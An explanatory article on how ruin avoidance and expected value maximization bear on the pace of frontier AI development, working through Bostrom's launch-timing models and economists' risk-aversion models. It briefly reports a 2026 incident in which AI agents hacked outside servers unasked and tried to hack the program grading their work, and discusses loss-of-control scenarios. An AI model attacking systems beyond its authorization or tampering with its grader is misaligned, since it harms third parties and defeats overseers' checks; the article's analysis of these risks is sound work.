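# Ruin avoidance versus expected value maximization in setting the pace of AI development

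## The decision: how much risk of ruin to accept, and how often

Ruin avoidance and expected value maximization are two ways of deciding how much danger to accept in return for a benefit. Someone who maximizes expected value weighs each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total, even if that option could end in disaster. Someone who prioritizes avoiding ruin limits the chance of a disaster from which nobody recovers, and compares benefits only among the options within that limit. The two methods lead to the same choice in most of life, but they can lead to different choices about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some of its builders expect to cure most major diseases and also fear losing control of.

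The question arises whenever a company trains a model more capable than any before it. Developers feed enormous amounts of data through a network of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. The developers do not write the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

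A frontier training run here covers the training itself, the company's internal use of the model and its public release. The definition must be this broad because trouble can start before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. One of those models was still in internal testing, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

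### Who decides, and what is at stake

Companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a law on models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk when they decide to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but each developer sets its own thresholds. The federal government relies on voluntary safety commitments, which six companies made in a White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The journalist Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Dario Amodei,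 who has called for slower progress, runs Anthropic, the company now winning the race.

The fear of ruin rests mainly on loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The argument is that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand the resulting systems. 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which raises this concern. If one of those systems pursues something its makers did not intend, and plans and hacks better than they do, they may be unable to stop it.

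There is evidence for some of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world would presumably recover from that, and the step from there to extinction is extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though it noted improvement in relevant areas.

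People who follow the field closely disagree about how far to extrapolate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that figure but is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. In a story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, an Associated Press reporter wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears of a cataclysm are.

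Delaying AI could also mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes in a world without superhuman AI. At that rate, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. That is an upper limit on the lives lost to the delay, since even a very capable AI would not prevent every death, and new treatments take years to test and distribute.

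### Ruin, expected value and the hazard rate

Ruin means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Mathematicians would call it an absorbing state, one that can be entered but never left, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't borrow. A country devastated by war is not ruined in this sense, because the survivors can rebuild. Much of what the law treats as catastrophic therefore falls far short of ruin. California's definition, for example, starts at a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. Loss of control counts as ruin only if people never regain it. This is a stricter condition than having "no clear path" back, since people might conceivably regain control after decades without it.

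Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a ticket costs $3 and pays either $10 or nothing on a fair coin toss, the buyer ends up $7 ahead or $3 behind. The expected value is ½ × $7 − ½ × $3 = $2, so anyone who maximizes expected value buys the ticket. A buyer with plenty of money should keep buying, because a thousand tickets will bring a profit close to $2,000. Maximizing expected value is attractive for small bets in large part because the results average out over many bets, which can't happen if one outcome makes further bets impossible.

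For dangers that persist over time, the useful measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that ruin happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 2% a year produces about a 1% chance of ruin in the first six months and about 18% over ten years. By comparison, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, so a single 1% risk of extinction equals at least 8,700 years of natural risk.

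AI can pose two kinds of hazard, a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State hazard builds up while a given model is in use. The longer people run the model, the more likely ruin becomes, just as an asteroid strike is more likely over a century than over a year. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, and taking the step slowly does not automatically make it smaller or larger. The risk of a frontier training run includes both hazards, since developers first create the model and then they and their customers run it for months.

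### What repetition does to a small risk

Suppose that every run carries the same probability of ruin, *p*, and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Humanity survives the first run with probability 1 − *p*, the first two with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of ruin is whatever remains:

| Risk per run | Ruin within 20 runs | Within 50 runs | Within 100 runs |
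|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

If each record-setting training run carries a 1% risk of ruin, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the 69th run. The more companies there are at the frontier, the sooner that happens. Five companies that each complete two such runs a year would get there in about seven years.

Both assumptions behind the table are open to question. Independence fails if the 1% mostly expresses ignorance about a single fact, such as whether present training methods are dangerous at all. Imagine even odds that each run carries a 2% risk and that no run carries any. The risk of the first run is still 1%, but the chance of ruin within 100 runs drops from 63% to 43%, because in half of the possible worlds the danger was never there. (In the other half it is 87%.)

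The assumption of a constant *p* is the weaker of the two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the view of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, the risk could fall from one run to the next, or rise as models grow more capable.

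If the risk falls fast enough from one run to the next, humanity has a chance of surviving an endless series of runs. If the risks of successive runs are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, …, each less than 1, the probability of surviving all of them is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. For small risks, this product is close to *e* raised to the power of minus their sum, so it stays above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every run, the sum is 2% and the probability of surviving every run is about 98%.

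Shrinking the risk of each run toward zero may not be enough to avoid ruin. If the second run carries half the risk of the first, the third run a third, and the fourth a quarter, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin is certain eventually. It can take a very long time, however. Starting again from 1%, the chance of ruin is about 5% after 100 runs and still only 13% after a million. A policy can keep the risk of ruin low over the next few decades yet fail to meet the condition for surviving forever, or the reverse.

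Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the same condition for danger that accrues continuously. They define cumulative risk, *X*, as the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. The probability of long-run survival is then *e*⁻ˣ, which is positive only if *X* is finite. In one of their illustrative simulations, the hazard rate rises at first and later falls as a richer society gives up more consumption for safety, and the probability of survival from the present onward is about 65%. It follows from their condition that if existing technology carries any constant state hazard, however small, halting development forever makes ruin certain eventually. If the only hazard is step hazard, complete stagnation is the safest course.

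### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Two analogies sum up the dispute, and the first is Russian roulette. A player loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. With a fresh spin each time, the player is more likely dead than alive after four rounds, but a player who is still alive can stop at any point and walk away unharmed. Bostrom lists Hunt and Yampolskiy, and Stuart Russell, among the writers who have likened the development of advanced AI to this game. An economic model by Charles Jones has a similar structure, in which each new technology brings some chance of catastrophe and a society that stops experimenting avoids the remaining risk.

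Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced and offers another, a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily risk of death. With the operation, the patient may die on the table or may gain many years in better health. It might make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the patient could die of the disease while waiting. On this view, humanity is also choosing between two dangerous paths. In Bostrom's model, which focuses on the interests of people already alive, accepting even a high risk of catastrophe is the better choice in many cases.

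Whether a safe alternative exists depends partly on whose survival is in question. Everyone now alive will die without a revolution in medicine, so the surgery comparison is a strong one for each of them. But ageing does not kill the species. The threat to humanity would have to come from something else, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and we can only estimate how serious it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, rightly complain that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which it cannot be if risky technology already exists. However, a background hazard of one in a million per year would justify accepting a very different level of risk from a hazard of 1% per year.

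The decision also depends on how often the risk recurs. Bostrom's surgery analogy assumes a single operation. He grants that superintelligence may instead arrive through a gradual series of advances and deployments, and treats it as a single launch for simplicity. If each new generation of models brings its own danger, the risk is repeated and the table above applies. The best reply is that one success could end the series. An AI that reliably did what people wanted might help make every later system safe, and the risks would then fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Nobody has yet shown that a first success would reduce later risks in this way.

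The patient also consents to the operation, whereas a handful of companies are choosing for everyone else. A Russian roulette player is out of danger after putting down the gun, but a developer who stops is still in danger if its rivals keep building AI.

The acceptable risk of ruin depends largely on whether AI development is more like a repeated gamble that the player can quit or a risky treatment for a patient with months to live. The player has little reason to accept even a 1% risk per round if the rounds continue indefinitely, while the patient may reasonably accept a much higher one-time risk.

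## What expected value recommends, for people alive now and for all generations

Anyone who calculates an expected value has to decide whose gains and losses to include. On a person-affecting view, only a choice's effects on people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, its effects on everyone who might ever live count, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. Two people who hold different views can agree on every fact about AI, both maximize expected value, and still want very different timetables.

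Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in the 2026 paper that contains the surgery analogy. He considers when to launch superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. In his models, a launch either kills everyone immediately or succeeds and brings medicine that keeps people young.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, humanity must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. A person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ without superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch. Someone who faces the same chance *m* every year can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which gives the average person 40 more years (roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch everyone keeps the death rate of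 a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives them roughly 1,400 more years.

Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀, in years adjusted for quality. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, since the dead gain nothing. Launching is therefore better if

(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

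which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life afterwards is longer but no better, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which gives 42 expected years, against 40 without the launch. If the new medicine raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life would raise the two thresholds to 98.6% and 66.7%.

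The 97% comes from the size of the potential gain. Any gamble that multiplies the stake by 35 has a positive expected value if the chance of winning is better than 1 in 35. The calculation provides no evidence about whether AI can deliver 1,400 years.

The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. Several online commenters on Bostrom's paper objected that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If every failure led to a fate as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would raise the threshold.

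### Waiting for a safer launch

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later, when safety research has made more progress. Suppose that this research cuts the risk at a steady rate *r*, so that a launch after *t* years carries a risk of *P*₀ × *e*⁻ʳᵗ, where *P*₀ is the risk today. A person alive now benefits only if they live to see the launch, which has probability *e*⁻ᵐᵗ, and if the launch succeeds. If life after a success is so good that little else matters, the best date is the one that maximizes

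*e*⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − *P*₀ × *e*⁻ʳᵗ).

A further wait pays for as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of being alive. When the risk stands at *P*, the chance of success is 1 − *P*, and it grows at a relative rate of *rP*/(1 − *P*). The chance of being alive shrinks at the rate *m*. The two balance when *rP* = *m*(1 − *P*), so the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

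*P*\* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If today's risk is already below *P*\*, waiting only loses lives. Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with the same balance between safety progress and the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and *r* = 0.35, so safety work removes about 30% of the remaining risk each year. For a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, *P*\* is 0.025/0.375, or 6.7%. The risk falls to that level after about three years. These inputs are illustrative, and *r* is the least certain because nobody has measured how fast a delay would make superintelligence safer.

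The best date also varies by person. With the same risk and the same safety progress, someone with ten years to live should accept a risk of up to 22%, and so launch today. Someone with 60 years left would wait about four years, until the risk fell to 4.5%. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and often less time to live. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would launch earlier for their sake.

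Bostrom considers the opposing idea that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later date. He rejects it, partly because of what old people want. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds offered a month or less.

The formula for *P*\* leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait, and it treats the value of life after a success as unlimited. Bostrom's fuller model accounts for both, and the acceptable launch risk becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). In the example above, if success brings 1,400 years of life, the acceptable risk falls only from 6.7% to 6.5%. If success brings only 60 years, the acceptable risk falls to 2.2% and the wait doubles to just over six years.

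In Bostrom's model, the acceptable risk also rises as life after a launch gets better, but only toward a limit of *m*/(*m* + *r*). Someone who expected paradise would still wait while the risk was falling fast enough, because the main danger of launching early is missing paradise altogether.

Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress. These are some of the results for a prize of 1,400 years:

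| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

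At a 50% risk, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed, because very slow progress gives little reason to wait and very fast progress soon finishes the work. The top row is the hardest to accept, since it implies that people who maximize their own life expectancy would launch today at an 80% risk of immediate death if there were no prospect of making the launch safer.

### Impatience, and a pause at the end

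Much of that willingness to gamble comes from counting a year of life in the 30th century as equal to a year now. Some people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a yearly discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while an expected 40 are worth 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%.

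Discounting the future at a modest, ordinary rate also changes the best launch dates, enough to overturn the most startling recommendations. In Bostrom's results, a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year justifies a wait of 2.6 years with discounting, compared with eight months without it. A 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years with discounting, whereas the undiscounted recommendation was to launch immediately.

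The best delay is shorter, by contrast, if AI makes life better. If a year of life after the launch is worth two years now, the best delay for a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. If the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry, since every year of delay postpones the better life. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is somewhat longer if people are averse to gambling with their remaining years.

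The calculations so far use a constant rate of safety progress, which is unlikely to hold. Researchers today can study only the forerunners of superintelligence. Once a system capable of it exists, they could study that system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore divides the time before full deployment into two phases. In the first, the capability does not yet exist, and in the second, developers have it but hold back from fully deploying it. In one scenario, safety work in the second phase cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on.

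If the capability arrived today with a 5% risk, the best pause in this scenario would last less than four months. For a 20% or a 50% risk it would last 1.3 years, and for an 80% risk 6.3 years. At the end of the 1.3-year pause, an initial risk of 20% would still be about 10%. Each pause ends just as the assumed progress slows down, so the assumed schedule determines the precise lengths. He also models safety tests, whose results can bring the launch forward or push it back.

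Bostrom then lets developers choose how quickly they reach the capability. Suppose it would normally take ten years, with safety work cutting a 20% risk by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan is to reach the capability immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Compared with taking the full ten years and then pausing for a few months, the launch comes nine years earlier, but the risk of extinction rises from about 8% to about 10%.

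The case for rushing to the capability and then pausing depends on the pause being fairly safe. Bostrom considers a version in which the yearly death rate doubles during the pause, which shortens the best pause for a 20% risk from 1.3 years to under seven months. But he assumes that the danger from superintelligence itself comes at launch, which treats a finished system as harmless while its developers study it. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that was still in internal testing, and a far more capable one might also do harm before it is deployed.

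To pause, a developer also needs time, and Bostrom estimates the front-runner's lead at a few months. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance if computing power built up in the meantime and made the next advance more abrupt.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

The impersonal view makes the stakes much larger. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity could create by settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

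Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay loses only the first part of that time. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk also wastes 1% of it, in expectation. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of well-being, should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

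The plan to reach the capability early and then pause gains nine years but adds about two percentage points of extinction risk. That could be a good trade for people alive today. On the impersonal view, however, avoiding two points of risk would justify a delay of at least 20 million years.

Even on this view, waiting has a cost, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. The formula *P*\* = *m*/(*m* + *r*) still applies if the goal is to maximize the chance that humanity reaches a safe and flourishing future, but *m* now stands for the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes. Suppose it is 0.1%, which is far above the natural rate and leaves room for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. With *r* = 0.35 and a 20% risk today, the acceptable launch risk is 0.001/0.351, or 0.28%, and the wait is about 12 years. The contrast is greater if safety work goes more slowly:

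| Yearly cut in a 20% risk | Best launch for a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying | Best launch for humanity with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | After 3 years, at 6.7% risk | After 12 years, at 0.28% risk |
| 10% | After 5 months, at 19% risk | After 29 years, at 0.9% risk |
| 1% | Now, at 20% risk | After 79 years, at 9% risk |

The same rule can therefore support haste or a long delay, depending on whose lives count. Neither column involves special aversion to risk. A person who would give up decades of progress to avoid a small chance of extinction may be maximizing expected value as strictly as one who wants to launch this year.

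The impersonal view does not always favour waiting. If safety work removed only 0.1% of the risk each year, it would barely keep pace with the background hazard. The acceptable launch risk would then be 50%, so with a 20% risk it would be best to launch immediately. A long delay is worthwhile only if safety work during that time reduces the risk from AI faster than other hazards add to the danger.

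It also matters what would be lost if AI replaced us. Many people who try to do the most good they can believe that AI calls for different reasoning from other policy questions because it threatens humanity's existence. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this belief to Bostrom's 2003 essay. One objection to the essay's conclusion is that an AI that replaced us might fill the galaxies with its own civilization. If the machines were conscious, their lives might be as good as ours, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave no civilization behind.

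Nobody knows whether our successors' lives would be just as valuable as ours, but the argument doesn't require certainty. Someone who was 90% sure they would be, and otherwise expected them to be worth nothing, would still lose a tenth of the future's value in expectation. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of a million years instead of ten million.

### Objections to the case for haste

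The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances and is alarmed that policymakers might use Bostrom's 2026 paper as a guide. He objects to its focus on people alive today, and on how long and how well they live rather than on what they want. He suspects ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also thinks developers should not take such a gamble without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

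Häggström expects Bostrom to escape such criticism by saying that he has merely worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did say something like this when readers raised similar objections. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views and wants to examine the parts one at a time. On consent, he answers that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still use an analysis of the options.

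The answer on consent has some merit, since voters could use such an analysis too, but no vote is planned and for now the companies are deciding. Bostrom's paper is also easy to read in the way Häggström fears. It says it does not endorse any particular policy, yet its conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence, an analogy that is much weaker on the impersonal view.

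The narrow focus is less of a departure for Bostrom than Häggström suggests. The new paper quantifies Bostrom's 2003 argument that a utilitarian with person-affecting views should emphasize speed, because people alive today need advanced technology soon if they are to live long enough to benefit from it.

Another objection starts from a footnote in the 2026 paper, where Bostrom says we can also read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. A policy with a 97% chance of killing everyone scores exactly the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, because each person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years either way. Both policies narrowly beat doing nothing. Most people would find the second monstrous, even though it would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody.

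A defender can reply that life expectancy is only one consideration. Killing people by lottery may be worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, even if the expected deaths are equal. A shared gamble also avoids sacrificing most people for a lucky few. Both replies have some merit, although developers who build the technology do more than let it happen. But both replies rely on rights and fairness, which the calculation leaves out. A more basic limitation is that, if only the lifespans of existing people count, extinction is no worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over disasters that humanity survives.

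A third complaint is that ordinary medical progress, perhaps with help from less capable AI, could also let people live much longer without superintelligence. This hardly affects the choice between now and never, since the threshold would still be 93% if medicine alone gave people another 100 years. But it makes the best date later. With a 20% risk and *r* = 0.35, the simple formula gives a wait of about five and a half years instead of three, and an acceptable risk of 2.8% instead of 6.7%.

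Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify more patience. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for a safer launch than they do by waiting ten years at present death rates. In his two-phase model, if the death rate fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause for a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

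Some readers complained that Bostrom treats a breakthrough in longevity medicine as a side case without estimating how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because someone who expects a breakthrough within a few decades already has a longer life to lose. Bostrom said in reply to a different comment that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, which he considers another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

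Finally, people alive today may themselves want humanity to continue, though the paper's readers disagreed about how strongly they want it. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Another pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan for people who do not exist yet. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens. That is true, but people can put themselves first and still care a good deal about whether anyone comes after them.

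Even a fairly weak concern for future generations could change the timetable. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Each person would lose 112 expected years, more than a whole life today, but would still have 1,008. The delay would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

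## How risk aversion changes the answer

The calculations so far are risk-neutral, so they treat a coin toss between 80 more years of life and immediate death as equal to 40 more years for certain. Most people would take the 40 years. Economists call this risk aversion, which means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. To account for it, they usually assign each outcome a utility, which may rise less than proportionally with the size of the outcome, and maximize expected utility instead of expected value.

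### Why even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk

An extra $1,000 a year can transform a poor person's life but makes no difference to a billionaire's. This is diminishing marginal utility, and economists often describe it with the constant-relative-risk-aversion function. If *c* is what a person consumes in a year, the utility of that year is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ),

or *ū* + ln *c* if γ = 1. The curvature, γ, controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ = 1 (log utility) and by three-quarters if γ = 2. The constant *ū* determines how good it is to be alive at all, on a scale where death counts as zero.

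*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets *ū*, the constant in the utility function, to match the value that Americans place on their lives. A common estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, log utility is then 6 + ln *c*, and utility at a curvature of 2 is 7 − 1/*c*. Both formulas equal 6 at today's consumption, but as consumption grows, log utility rises without limit while utility at a curvature of 2 never reaches 7.

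Suppose that an AI will either kill everyone or immediately multiply everyone's consumption. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the new utility is more than 6:

| Consumption after success | Log utility | Highest acceptable risk | Utility at curvature 2 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
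| 55 times | 10.0 | 40% | 6.98 | 14% |
| Infinite | Infinite | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

At a utility curvature of 2, people already have six-sevenths of the highest utility that money could give them, so no amount of growth justifies more than a one-in-seven risk of death. At a curvature of 3, the limit is one in 13. Under log utility, a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain death, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

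### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines a planner who wants the greatest total utility for everyone and must decide how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors' consumption stays constant afterward. If the planner uses the AI for *T* years, consumption grows by a factor of *e*^(0.1*T*) and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−0.01*T*).

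One more year of AI brings a gain of 10% of consumption, at the price of a 1% chance of losing everything. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as 1% × *v* is less than 10%, so the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. The curvature determines how fast it rises:

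| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Under log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a rise in living standards about three times as large as the 18-fold rise in the United States since 1870. If the curvature of utility is 2, the planner stops AI development after consumption has grown by slightly more than 50%.

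If the hazard rate is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should shut the AI down immediately at any of these curvatures, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. The dividing line is about 1.7% a year. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, and nobody can measure the real rate precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that line.

The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should be willing to start using the AI at a hazard rate of up to 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 0.8%.

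### Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment when society adopts AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With it, growth rises to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

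| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limit for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 is now 7.1%, half of one in seven, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of the same gain. Halving the death rate has a far larger effect than infinite wealth because extra consumption in a given year has diminishing returns, while an extra year of life counts in full, apart from discounting. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units".

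Concern for future generations can therefore raise the acceptable risk in this model. If a million people are born every year, the population settles at 100 million with a death rate of 1% and at 200 million with a death rate of 0.5%. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to every generation should then accept a risk of almost 50% to halve the death rate. The earlier argument for waiting millions of years to avoid a small risk of extinction doesn't apply here, because Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never and so cannot get the longer lives later at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if safety work can make AI less dangerous.

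### Why economists' answers differ by a factor of thousands

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion with the same kind of utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare 1.75% growth under human control with 30% growth after an AI takes over the important decisions. People enjoy the faster growth if the AI shares human goals and die immediately if it doesn't. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of death of up to 45% under log utility (a curvature of 1), 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% at a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most estimates of individuals' risk aversion.

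At a curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts thousands of times more risk mainly because Jones assigns a much lower value to being alive than Growiec and Prettner do, so curvature alone does not explain the difference. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of life to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for Jones's average American, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

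In the table below, the right-hand column keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption:

| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Jones's valuation is better grounded, because it matches the figures government agencies use to decide how much to spend on saving lives. The near-total rejection of risk at curvatures above 1 is therefore less robust than it looks. However, both columns assume that a person's attitude to money also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner call this uncharted territory. They point out that humanity may have reason to fear extinction more than individuals fear an equal chance of their own death, because after an individual dies,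 other people can still have children.

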